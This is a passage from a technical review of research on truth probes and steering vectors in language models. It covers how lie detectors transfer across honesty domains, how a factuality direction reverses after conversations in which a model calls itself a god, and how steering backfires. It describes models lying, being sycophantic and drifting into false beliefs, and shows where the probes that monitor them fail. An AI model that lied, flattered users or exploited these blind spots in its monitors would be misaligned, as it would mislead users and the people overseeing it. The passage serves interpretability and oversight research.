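| Definitional | Water has the formula H₂O | Water has the formula CO₂ |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | A correct verdict on whether an action is wrong | An incorrect verdict |
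| Sycophantic lying | The model repeats its original answer, and the user agrees with it | The model switches to a different answer that the user prefers |
| Expectation-inverted lying | A false statement, after an instruction to pretend to be dishonest | A true statement, after the same instruction |

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from its own domain. Probes for the five ordinary kinds of truth also transferred well to each other. For example, the definitional probe scored 0.99 on empirical truth. These five probes also transferred to some earlier honesty benchmarks, which covered insider trading, role-playing and deliberate underperformance, but they scored only about 0.55 on the two lying datasets. Transfer in the other direction was also poor. The sycophancy probe scored 0.60 on definitional truth, and the expectation-inverted probe scored about 0.28 on the five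 ordinary kinds.

The score of 0.28 depends heavily on how the statements are labeled. In the expectation-inverted dataset, a true statement counts as a lie because the user asked for dishonesty. A probe that learned literal truth from that dataset would have its labels backwards and score near 0 on ordinary facts. With literal labels, the same probe would have scored 0.72. As in Othello, where "mine" and "black" are different properties, the apparent reversal depends partly on which property the researcher calls the feature.

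Sycophancy doesn't have this problem, but a sycophantic answer may not be a lie. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, first without any context and then with a message from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. If the model changed its answer to match, they counted this as a lie. But an expert's opinion is evidence, so a changed answer could reflect a changed belief, in which case a truth probe should find no lie. The model also changed its answer more often when it had been less confident, which fits this reading. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they used only questions that the model had originally answered correctly. This removes some doubtful cases, but the expert's message could also have changed the model's belief on those questions.

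A probe trained on all the domains together performed about as well as the best individual probe on each dataset, including both lying sets. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it.

### Why the ordinary cosine misleads

Whether two probes point the same way turns out to be a poor guide to whether they give the same readings. A probe's weights can be large along dimensions where the activations hardly vary. These weights change the direction a lot and the readings very little. In the 8,192-dimensional space that Ying and colleagues studied, the activations vary mostly along fewer than 100 dimensions. They therefore compare two probes, w_A and w_B, by a cosine weighted by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations:

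cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) √(w_BᵀΣw_B)).

Suppose the activations have two coordinates, with variances of 100 and 0.01, and the probes are (1, 5) and (1, −5). Their ordinary cosine is −0.92, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. Their variance-weighted cosine is 0.995, because they differ only in the second coordinate, which barely varies across activations.

Ying and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset, tested it on another, and compared its AUROC with its cosine similarity to the probe trained on the test dataset. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, and the ordinary cosine explained 56%. In earlier work by Azizian and colleagues, the ordinary cosine explained only 35% of the variation in the change in AUROC. The low cosines in that earlier work are therefore weak evidence about whether the probes read the same property, but the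 failed transfers are still relevant evidence.

Ying and colleagues leave the reason for the close fit to future work, but the formula suggests one. The product w_AᵀΣw_B is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, so the weighted cosine is the correlation between those scores. The probe trained on the test domain is almost perfect there, so any probe whose scores correlate strongly with its scores must rank the examples in nearly the same order and therefore have a high AUROC.

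This makes the weighted cosine a good measure of agreement, but not an independent explanation of transfer. Researchers also can't use it to predict how a probe will do on an unlabelled new domain, because computing it requires a second probe trained with labels from that domain. With those labels, they could measure the AUROC directly.

### Before and after chat training

Ying and colleagues also compared base models with the chat models that developers had further trained from them. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of Llama with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. Qwen models showed a similar drop in alignment, but only with stronger regularisation, which keeps a probe's weights small.

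This suggests that training can make a direction generalize less well across kinds of statement, without any change in architecture. Ying and colleagues suggest that this may explain why chat models are more sycophantic. That is possible, but the comparison shows only that the two changes occur together. Even the base models' score of 0.74 is too low for reliable detection.

### What a jointly trained probe proves

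A probe may work in every domain because the domains share a direction, or because the probe adds up a separate direction for each domain, like u1 + u2 in the toy example. Such a sum wouldn't work in a new domain with a different direction.

Azizian and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by adding together the weights of seven separately trained probes. The sum performed about as well as a probe trained on all seven tasks. They take this as evidence that the directions are nearly orthogonal, reasoning that overlapping probes would interfere with each other. But seven identical probes would also add up to a working probe. The result shows that the probes don't cancel each other out, which would be true whether their directions are shared or separate.

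Ying and colleagues used a procedure they call Stratified INLP, based on a method called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear probe on all domains and keep its direction, v1, as a unit vector.
2. Remove that direction from every activation h by replacing it with h − (v1·h)v1. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat. This gives a series of general directions, all perpendicular to each other.
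3. Do the same for groups of domains that still share information, such as the definitional, empirical and fictional datasets.
4. Train probes on each domain separately, using only what is left. Their directions are candidates for domain-specific truth directions.

Ying and colleagues extracted five general directions. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical truth to 1.00 on insider trading, and the other four also worked across domains. The directions from the last step had high accuracy in their own domain but were mostly near chance elsewhere. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and domain-specific directions coexist.

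The procedure could produce similar results in a network with no shared truth direction. Suppose each of ten domains stores truth, c = ±1, along its own direction, perpendicular to the other nine. The joint probe points along the sum of the ten directions and classifies statements correctly in every domain, so the first step finds a "general" direction. After that direction is removed, a probe trained on one domain gives 0.9c there and −0.1c in each of the others. With some noise, its accuracy in the other domains would be hard to distinguish from chance, so the last step finds ten "specific" directions.

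Ying and colleagues found five directions that work in all ten domains, which counts against this simple version. In the example, no second direction could work in all ten once the first was removed. But real activations are noisy, and removing a probe's direction usually leaves some of the information behind. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not ideal for erasing a concept, so several general directions could still be sums of separate directions.

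A language model wrote the examples for four of the domains, and Ying and colleagues note that this may have introduced spurious features. A direction that works in only one domain could reflect habits of phrasing in that dataset rather than truth, and new examples from the same dataset would share those habits. Wording-only baselines like Garg's would help to check this.

A second method supports the idea of partly shared directions. Ying and colleagues erased the linear information about one kind of truth, then trained new probes on the other domains. These probes remained perfect in their own domains and transferred to some of the others, but failed completely on the rest. Which transfers succeeded depended on the kind of truth erased. These results fit poorly with either complete sharing or complete separation.

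The most direct way to distinguish a shared direction from a sum is to test the joint probe on a domain left out of its training. For factual statements, the results support a shared direction. Bürger and colleagues' general direction worked on omitted topics and new sentence types, and Marks and Tegmark's probes trained on number comparisons also worked on Spanish vocabulary. For a model's own answers, Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six tasks, and the probes lost much of their accuracy on tasks left out of training. The number of training domains may matter. Ying and colleagues cite work by Liu and co-workers in which probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly to other tasks, while probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy.

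The joint probe that recovered the two lying datasets was scored by cross-validation on domains that were all in its training data, so it has not passed such a test. Its scores show that one linear readout can cover these domains, but not that the readout would detect a new kind of lie. Ying and colleagues warn that even broadly trained probes may miss new kinds of lies.

### Specific directions steer better than the general one

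Ying and colleagues then tested whether these directions affect a model's answers. They used Llama-8B and 1,024 factual questions, each paired with the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They added a multiple of each direction to the output of the MLP in layer 15 and measured how this changed the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one.

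On average, the domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05, which increases the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, which reduces those odds by about 7%. The effects were largest when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, at +0.10 and −0.11. Most domain-specific directions worked mainly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

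Ying and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the questions were all factual, so they suit directions from factual datasets better than the general direction, which also contains variation related to sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. The second is that the general direction may be a superposition of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output. The joint probe would then have found a sum of specific directions rather than a shared one.

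But the vectors they added were probe weights, and as the "cat" and "happy" example showed, adding a probe's weights can change other features. A joint probe has to avoid interference from many domains, so its weights may be especially unsuitable for steering. Marks and Tegmark found that difference-in-means directions influenced a model's output more than directions from other probing methods, although the methods classified statements with similar accuracy. The general direction's failure therefore doesn't rule out a different vector that would make the model more truthful in every domain. The experiment also tested only one kind of question, so it can't show whether any of these directions affects factual answers, ethical judgements and replies to a mistaken user in the same way.

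## A factuality direction that reverses during a conversation

A probe can fail on new kinds of statements, and also on statements it has already classified correctly if a conversation comes before them. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracks a factuality direction through several conversations replayed to Gemma 3 27B, a Google chat model. By the end of two of them, the direction ranked wrong answers about the conversation's topic above right ones.

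### How to measure a reversal

Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. They removed unclear cases by hand and balanced the set between "Yes" and "No" answers. Generic questions covered basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") and the model's identity ("Are you a large language model?"). Other questions concerned the topic of one conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", which asks about subjective experience.

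The researchers gave Gemma each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the residual stream activation at the answer token. They trained a logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions to predict from this activation whether the answer was correct. The regression's weights give the factuality direction. Because the researchers supplied both answers, they could see how the model represents an answer it would not have given.

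The margin summarises how well the direction separates right answers from wrong ones:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)].

The sum is over the questions q, where φ is the regression's score, a⁺ is the correct answer and a⁻ is the wrong one. If the correct answer to a question scores 3 and the wrong one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores after a conversation are −1 and 2, it adds −3. If the conversation instead lowers both scores by 4, to −1 and −6, the question still adds 5. A shifted threshold therefore can't make the margin negative. The margin can be negative even when only some questions have reversed, since contributions of 2, 2 and −7 add up to −3.

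### Opposite day

The first test used a direction fitted on questions with no text before them. Lampinen and colleagues then put a short script before the held-out questions. In it, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for opposite answers, and the model answers two questions wrongly, claiming for instance that the Earth is larger than the sun. The margin shrank after the announcement and became negative after the two wrong answers. A direction fitted to ethical questions reversed in the same way.

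Gemma's answers changed too, with accuracy on general facts falling from 99.0% to 11.8%. The direction might therefore have tracked the expected answer rather than the true one, since the two always matched in the training data. To separate them, Lampinen and colleagues refitted the direction on training data that included opposite-day versions of the generic questions, still labelled by the facts. A direction that tracked the expected answer would classify those examples backwards. They used the refitted direction for the main conversation experiments.

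They also chose the layer partly by how well the regression classified held-out generic questions after the conversations they studied. This choice is part of why generic facts look stable in the results below. But in the layers they analysed, topic questions always had a lower margin than generic ones at the end of a conversation.

### Two conversations that reverse the direction

One conversation is about whether the model is conscious. It is part of an exchange that co-author Murray Shanahan had published in earlier work with another researcher. In the other conversation, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some Indian traditions) and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma had produced neither conversation, but Lampinen and colleagues inserted the text as though it had.

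The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same through both conversations, while the margin for topic questions became negative. The table gives the accuracy of Gemma's own answers.

| Questions | No preceding text | After opposite-day script | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
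| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The chakras result is easier to interpret than the consciousness result, because the right answer to a question about an AI's consciousness is open to dispute. The question sets may also be small, since the three consciousness figures match 19, 10 and 8 right answers out of 22.

Models are known to drift in conversations like these. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes work by Lu and co-workers, who found that models drift along an "Assistant Axis" in activation space during long conversations, especially those involving self-reflection or vulnerable users.

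Several variations help to show what causes the reversal:

- **Gemma's own replies.** Lampinen and colleagues repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies. The margin reversed much as before, so the replayed script was not the cause.
- **An argument.** In another script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth according to which side Gemma was playing.
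- **A correction.** They extended the chakras conversation with a turn in which the user asks for a review and the model criticises its earlier claims. The margin for chakras questions rose sharply but did not become positive. The margin for generic questions unexpectedly fell, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly.
- **Stories.** When the user asked for a story about a civilisation inside the sun and the model supplied one, the margin hardly changed. A story about a language model that becomes conscious had a larger effect, but still much less than the conversations.

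The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3, and the 4B version showed little change. The smallest model may make less use of a long context. The opposite-day reversal also appeared in Qwen3 14B, which comes from a different developer, but Lampinen and colleagues couldn't test that model on the conversations. With no preceding text, it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly, so there was no reliable starting point from which to measure a reversal.

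The reversal does not come from using truth labels, because it also appeared with Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which looks for a direction that scores "Yes" and "No" consistently without such labels. Of 100 CCS runs, 70 found a direction that correctly classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions when no text preceded them. After a conversation, these directions were usually at or below chance on questions about its topic, and often below chance even on generic ones.

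### Steering that reverses after one conversation

For the steering test, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a different direction, at the token just before the answer, to predict whether the correct answer was "Yes" or "No". The training data again included opposite-day examples. With no preceding text, pushing Gemma's activations along this direction made it answer "Yes" more often, as intended. The same push made "No" more likely after the chakras conversation, but still favoured "Yes" after the consciousness conversation.

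This is direct evidence against the same-effect claim for that direction. It doesn't show that the factuality direction's effect reverses, because the two directions come from different tokens, and the activation before an answer has a different role from the activation on it. Lampinen and colleagues list this as a limitation. They also tested few conversations, did not identify the mechanism behind the changes, and can't rule out that asking a question changes the role the model is playing.

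### Did the direction change its meaning, or was the label wrong?

One interpretation is that the direction first represented truth and then came to represent falsehood on one topic. Another is that it always represented something like "what the current speaker would assert", and researchers mislabelled it as truth because an AI assistant normally asserts true things. On the second interpretation, the claim that the feature keeps one meaning still holds once the feature is redefined, as it did for "my disc" in Othello.

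The opposite-day refit is evidence against the simplest version of the mislabelling reply, in which the direction marks whichever answer the model is about to give. It doesn't rule out a direction that marks what the speaker sincerely believes. Someone playing opposite day gives answers they believe to be false, so their beliefs still match the truth, and such a direction would pass the opposite-day test. It would still reverse in the chakras conversation, where the character presents its claims as sincere.

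That version explains most of the results. A believer in chakras can still know that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum, so the direction still works on generic facts. The two sides of the argument have opposite beliefs, so the margin swings when the model switches between them. A storyteller doesn't believe the story, so stories have little effect. Lampinen and colleagues also attribute the changes to role-play rather than a change in the model's knowledge. The change-of-meaning interpretation needs the extra assumption that the direction's meaning reverses only for the topic under discussion.

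Two results fit the mislabelling reply less well. The margin did not become positive after the correction, even though the current speaker had by then disowned the claims about chakras. Relabelling a direction also doesn't explain why the effect of pushing along it reverses. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) goes further than this reply and rejects the idea that researchers are probing or steering concepts at all. It instead relates probe scores to representations conditioned on the model's answer.

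### An experiment that would separate them

The chakras result doesn't distinguish between the two interpretations because the character was wrong about every topic question. A better test would use a speaker who is right about some parts of a topic and wrong about others. The table shows the sign of the score each kind of direction should give.

| Answer to a topic question | Direction for truth | Direction for the speaker's belief | Truth direction that has reversed on this topic |
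|---|---|---|---|
| True, and the speaker accepts it | + | + | − |
| True, but the speaker rejects it | + | − | − |
| False, but the speaker accepts it | − | + | + |
| False, and the speaker rejects it | − | − | + |

After the chakras conversation, Gemma got 0% of the topic questions right, so every answer belonged to the second or third row, where the last two columns agree. Answers in the first or fourth row would be needed to distinguish the two columns. The existing consciousness data could be a first check, because Gemma still answered 36.4% of those questions correctly. If the direction tracks the speaker's belief, the questions Gemma answered correctly should tend to have positive margins even at the end of the conversation.

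Researchers could then train a probe on all four rows from many conversations, with truth as the label, and test it on a conversation left out of training. If the new probe succeeded, a constant truth direction would exist and the original probe would have missed it. To test the direction's effects as well, they would have to push activations along it at the same token before and after each conversation.

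### What probes follow when a model plays a character

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used statements from all four rows, but studied role-play instead of long conversations. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B play 15 historical characters, such as Darwin, and scored statements with a truth probe. They compared false statements that the character would have accepted with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. For example, Darwin would have accepted that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves.

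If the direction represented the speaker's belief, it would separate these two groups as widely as it separates true statements from false ones. When a prompt described the character, Llama took on that identity in every test, but the two groups' scores stayed close, with falsehoods the character would accept scoring slightly higher. Even fine-tuning on the character's answers moved them by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. A form of training that made the model broadly misaligned moved false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28.

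This is good evidence that some truth directions don't track what the speaker would endorse. The statements appeared in the user's message, so the character wasn't the one making them, but Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they placed the statements in the model's reply. They also report a cosine of −0.003 between the truth direction and a direction for what the character would endorse, though an ordinary cosine is a poor guide to whether two probes give the same readings. They trained their truth probe on plain text, and in Llama it fell to chance at layers 24 to 30 when statements had chat formatting, so they relied on layer 56.

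von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, came closer to the mislabelling question. They asked whether probes follow the beliefs of a character or those of the default assistant, which they define by the answers it consistently gives when it has no reason to lie. Their 15 characters include a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. They recorded 8,916 answers from three models, one of them the Gemma 3 27B that Lampinen and colleagues used.

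In the first test, the true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and the false ones followed a character prompt, so a probe could separate them by detecting which prompt was used. In the second, both the true and the false answers followed the character prompt. In the third, the prompt described a character with a private false belief, such as that 7 × 6 is 13, and stated that the model's reply could agree or disagree with that belief. The table gives AUROC for four probes on Gemma 3 27B.

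| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Private false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts stated in a chat | 0.735 | 0.668 | 0.000 |
| The same facts, chemical symbols, and questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.945 | 0.900 | 0.999 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or untruthful | 0.982 | 0.201 | 0.601 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict information in the prompt | 0.885 | 0.934 | 1.000 |

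The 0.000 in the first row is what we would expect if the mislabelling reply is right. The probe was trained on true and false statements, but in this test its output matched the character's belief every time. The second probe, trained on much the same facts, almost always matched the truth instead. In a separate check on Llama, leaving out the chemical symbols made almost no difference, so the instructions to answer wrongly probably account for the improvement. The activations therefore contain information about both the truth and the character's belief, and the training data determine which one a probe detects.

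That makes the reversal in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations harder to explain, because their refit also used examples with an instruction to answer wrongly. A long conversation may have a stronger effect than a one-line character prompt. von Klinski and colleagues tested only single exchanges and leave longer ones to future work. The choice of token may also matter, because their probe reads the marker at the end of the reply rather than the answer itself. On Llama 3.3 70B, moving an earlier truth probe from the last token of the statement to that marker raised its AUROC in the first test from 0.628 to 0.900. Running the second probe in the table on the chakras conversation would help distinguish these possibilities.

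Even this probe scored only 0.693 on Gemma 3 27B for the wizard when both answers followed the character prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models mix facts about well-documented fictional worlds with facts about the real one.

### Refitting the direction in each context

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, fitted a new factuality direction in each context instead of reusing the same one. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to judge true and false statements, instructing it to be honest in one condition and to lie in the other. They computed a difference-in-means direction for each condition at each layer.

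The two directions were nearly parallel in the early layers where they first appeared. They began to diverge around layer 9, became perpendicular, and were almost opposite in later layers. Within each condition, a linear classifier could still separate true statements from false ones. The same pattern appeared when the model was instructed to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, and when it played roles such as a salesperson with a reason to exaggerate.

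A direction with a constant meaning could produce this reversal, even though it looks like a change in meaning from one context to another. If the direction in the later layers represents "the answer will be 'True'", it will point from false statements to true ones when the model is honest and from true to false when the model lies. The early layers would then represent whether the statement is true, and the later layers which answer the model will give. Yang and colleagues describe a similar sequence, in which the model first retrieves the fact and then transforms it to suit the instruction.

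They also found some of the components involved, a handful of attention heads in the middle layers. Replacing these heads' activations in the honest run with averages from the lying run changed the model's answers and rotated the factuality direction. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. They conclude that the rotation and the lying have a common cause, not that one causes the other.

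It is unclear whether the same process explains the reversal in Gemma. Lampinen and colleagues found the reversal in the first layers where the factuality direction was reliable, around layers 24 to 26, so they saw no earlier layer where the topic questions still ranked correctly. But they recorded activations after the model had received an answer, when an intermediate step of this kind might already be over.

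### What sparse autoencoders assume about a sequence

Lampinen and colleagues extend their warning to SAEs, because researchers usually assume that an SAE feature has the same meaning throughout a text. They cite *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which examines a related assumption about when features fire.

SAE training adds up a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty for each token separately. Lubana and colleagues show that this is equivalent to assuming a probability distribution for the feature strengths z₁, …, z_T at T positions that splits into independent factors:

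P(z₁, …, z_T) = P(z₁) × … × P(z_T).

The two assumptions are that the features at one position carry no information about the features at another, and that the number of active features follows the same distribution early and late in a text. Real activations violate both. In the two language models measured, activations occupied more dimensions at later positions, and the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of an activation's variance.

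They also prove that an accurate SAE must use different sets of features for some neighbouring activations if activations vary locally in at least as many dimensions as the SAE has active features. The active features could then change during a conversation even if the activation barely changes.

A feature can violate the independence assumption and still keep one meaning. A feature for "this is a legal document" might fire on every token of a contract and never in a recipe. Its activity at one position would then predict its activity at the next, but it would mean the same thing at both. The assumption is also only a preference built into training, so an SAE can still learn features with correlated activity. The reversal that Lampinen and colleagues found is more direct evidence against stable meanings, although they tested probe directions, not SAE features.

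Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into a part that attention to earlier tokens can predict and a sparse part for new information. It reconstructed activations about as accurately as ordinary SAEs. They applied it to the first 350 tokens of each of 1,000 chats. In a two-dimensional map, only the predictable part cleanly separated the user's tokens from the assistant's.

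Information about who is speaking would help interpret a direction that tracks the speaker's beliefs. But most of the chats contained only one exchange within those 350 tokens, and the test only distinguished the user from the assistant. It did not distinguish an assistant in its usual character from one that has come to call itself a god.

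## Steering vectors that fail or backfire on some inputs

In Gemma, a single conversation reversed the effect of a yes/no direction. Steering vectors can also backfire without any conversation, on the same kind of questions used to produce them. Such failures are evidence against the same-effect claim for that vector. They may also mean that the behaviour has different directions in different regions, but a vector can fail for several other reasons.

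### How to measure steering on each input

A common recipe is Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which Panickssery and colleagues introduced in work published in 2024. Braun applied it to Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions that each cover one behaviour. One question offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, and choosing the 10 dollars counts as the target behaviour, a preference for immediate rewards. For each training question x, Braun appended the matching answer y⁺ and, in a separate run, the non-matching answer y⁻. He recorded the activation a at the answer token in layer 13. The steering vector is the average difference over N = 250 questions:

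s = (1/N) Σ [a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻)].

Braun then added λs to the model's activations, usually with λ = 1, while it answered 500 new questions. He scored each question by the matching answer's logit (its score before the softmax) minus the other answer's logit, which equals the log-odds of the matching answer against the other. If steering raises the matching answer's logit from 2 to 3.5 and the other's stays at 3, the difference rises from −1 to 0.5, so the effect is +1.5.

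An average over questions can hide failures. If steering has effects of +4, +1 and −2 on three questions, the average is +1, even though the effect on one of them was in the wrong direction. Braun therefore also reports the share of questions that are "anti-steerable", meaning that steering has a negative effect on them. This share ignores the size of the effect, so −0.01 counts as much as −3.

### One question in three moves the wrong way

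The first large study of these failures was *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, by Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024). As Braun recounts, they tested CAA on Llama 2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat and found that its effect varied widely between inputs and was the opposite of what was intended on a significant portion of them. Some behaviours were much easier to steer than others, and these were largely the same in both models. Vectors had less effect when the prompt included added instructions encouraging or discouraging the behaviour. They transferred best when the model showed the behaviour without steering.

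Tan and colleagues traced part of the variation to the answer tokens. Suppose a steering vector adds 1 to the log-odds of the matching answer and 2 to the log-odds of "A" over "B". The matching answer then gains 3 when it is A and loses 1 when it is B. Steering backfires on the half of the questions where the matching answer is B, even though both effects are the same in every context. Tan and colleagues found such biases even when the training answers were balanced between A and B. Balancing cancels the letters' contribution to the average, so the bias must have another source, for instance an overlap between the behaviour's own direction and the direction for "A".

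In Braun's experiments, steering shifted the model in the wrong direction on about a third of all questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. For the six behaviours that were hardest to steer, it was around half, as we would expect from a push unrelated to the behaviour, so those vectors are better described as ineffective than as reversed. The six easiest behaviours are stronger evidence of real reversals. Their average effects were between 2.12 and 3.15, depending on the type of training prompt, yet steering still shifted the model in the wrong direction on 9.5% to 22.5% of their questions.

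### Geometric predictors of success

Braun looked for properties of the training activations that predict which behaviours a vector can steer. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the individual differences that went into it. The other is how well the two classes separate when projected onto the steering direction, measured by

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(var⁺ + var⁻)).

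If the two means are at 1 and −1 and each class has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the classes hardly overlap. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. Across the 36 behaviours, higher values of both measures went with larger average effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired, and these correlations were statistically significant.

Differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, so the length of a steering vector relative to the differences it averages gives an idea of how much they agree. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the easiest behaviours and more than four times as long for the hardest. If the differences for one behaviour all have similar lengths, these ratios imply an average cosine with the steering vector of about 0.5 for the easiest behaviours and below 0.25 for the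 hardest. Even behaviours that are easy to steer therefore show only moderate agreement.

The answer letters can also cause low agreement, even if the behaviour has the same direction in every context. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 for a matching answer and 0 for a non-matching one, and the second is 1 for "A" and −1 for "B". When B matches, the difference is (1, −1) − (0, 1) = (1, −2), and when A matches, it is (1, 2). With equal numbers of each, the average is (1, 0), which is the direction of the behaviour, but its cosine with each individual difference is only 0.45.

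Braun's comparison of training prompts also suggests that agreement between the individual differences is not what makes steering work. He made vectors from seven types of prompt, some of which added instructions or worked examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. These additions made the differences agree much more closely. With some prompt types, ten pairs produced nearly the same vector as 500 for most behaviours. But no type of prompt steered clearly better than the others, and each type moved 29% to 43% of questions the wrong way. A likely reason is that the same instruction adds the same component to every difference, whether or not that component affects the behaviour. However, Braun tested every vector on one prompt format, which may favour vectors made from similar prompts.

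Braun also projected the activations onto directions from two kinds of linear classifier. These directions separated the classes almost completely, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence that a usable direction exists, because Braun did not test the classifiers on held-out activations.

### Rival explanations

Braun considers four hypotheses for why steering vectors fail on some inputs. Adding the vector may move activations outside the range that later layers can handle, or change other features by accident. A single vector may be too simple to produce the behaviour. Different inputs may need vectors of different sizes. Or the geometry may change with the context, so that a direction fitted on some inputs is wrong for others. He concludes that the main problem is that directions differ across inputs, and that a single vector is often too simple for behaviours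 with a nonlinear representation. He acknowledges that his evidence is correlational.

Steering may fail or backfire on some inputs because a direction's meaning changes between regions, but we have to distinguish this explanation from three other possible causes. The table gives an observation that would support each of the four explanations.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
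| The behaviour has a different direction in each region | A vector fitted in one region works on new inputs there, but other regions' vectors do not |
| The vector is a noisy estimate | Failures become rarer as the number of training pairs grows |
| The step size is wrong for some inputs | On inputs that backfire, a smaller push along the same vector has the intended effect |
| The behaviour is really several properties | Failures become rarer when researchers define each property separately |

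Sampling noise in the steering vectors is unlikely to explain most of the failures in Braun's paper. For most behaviours, vectors computed from random subsets of 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from all 500. The subsets came from the same 500 pairs, which raises the cosine slightly. But even if the difference vectors for individual pairs are four times as long as their mean vector, 250 pairs should give a vector with a cosine of about 0.97 to the one unlimited data would give.

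The evidence on step size is less conclusive. Braun found that the lengths of the differences varied by a similar proportion in easy and hard behaviours, and concluded that variation in length is not the main problem. But those lengths measure how far apart the activations for the two answers are, which isn't necessarily the size of push that a new question needs. The hardest behaviours also had the shortest steering vectors, so they received a weaker push at λ = 1. That could explain their small average effects, but is less likely to explain effects in the wrong direction, since a weaker push usually has a smaller effect of the same sign. Too strong a push can reverse the effect, as in the two-neuron network once x passes 1. Braun tried seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, but used them to measure the average response for each behaviour, not to test whether a smaller push would have worked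 on the questions that backfired.

Some of the behaviours may also combine several properties. For example, one question about social engineering asks whether the model would agree to communicate its true motives even if this harms its goals, and "No" counts as the target behaviour. Refusing to endorse an honest statement may not have the same representation as endorsing a manipulative one. If a dataset contains both kinds of question, the average difference could fit neither, even if each property has a single direction everywhere.

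Behaviours that were easy to steer with one of the seven prompt types were usually easy to steer with the others, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of types. Correlations for individual questions were much more mixed, and some were negative, so questions that backfired with one vector often responded well to another vector for the same behaviour. This makes it less likely that some questions lie in regions where the behaviour can't be steered at all. It is compatible with region-specific directions, since the vectors differed, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, and each could have suited different questions.

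### Vectors fitted to clusters

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It starts from a 2025 paper by Braun and four co-authors, which found that the differences for many behaviours point in scattered directions. Raval, Song and colleagues studied two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct, and generated thousands of contrasting examples for each of eight behaviours and personality traits.

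For corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown), Raval and colleagues used k-means to cluster Llama's activations for non-matching answers. They then computed a separate difference in means for each cluster, using the matching answers that corresponded to its members. In a two-dimensional plot, the cluster vectors lay far from the global vector and formed distinct groups. The researchers conclude that different regions need different steering directions, and that the global vector is a compromise between them.

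They don't report a comparison with random groups of the same size, which would show how far apart the vectors would be without regional structure. With more than 2,000 questions, noise alone probably wouldn't separate them much unless the clusters were very small. A bigger concern is that the clustering can create the separation. In the answer-letter example, k-means could divide the non-matching answers into those at (0, 1), which end in "A", and those at (0, −1), which end in "B". Each answer's matching partner has the other letter, so the two cluster vectors would be (1, −2) and (1, 2). The cosine between these is −0.6, and both are far from the global vector (1, 0), even though the behaviour has the same direction throughout.

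Raval and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers, so their non-matching answers should include both letters. They found clearer groups of cluster vectors for the four multiple-choice behaviours than for the four personality traits, which had no answer letters. We would expect this if the letters produced the groups, but the behaviours and traits also differ in other ways. Clustering the A and B answers separately would test this explanation.

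### What the distortion ratio measures

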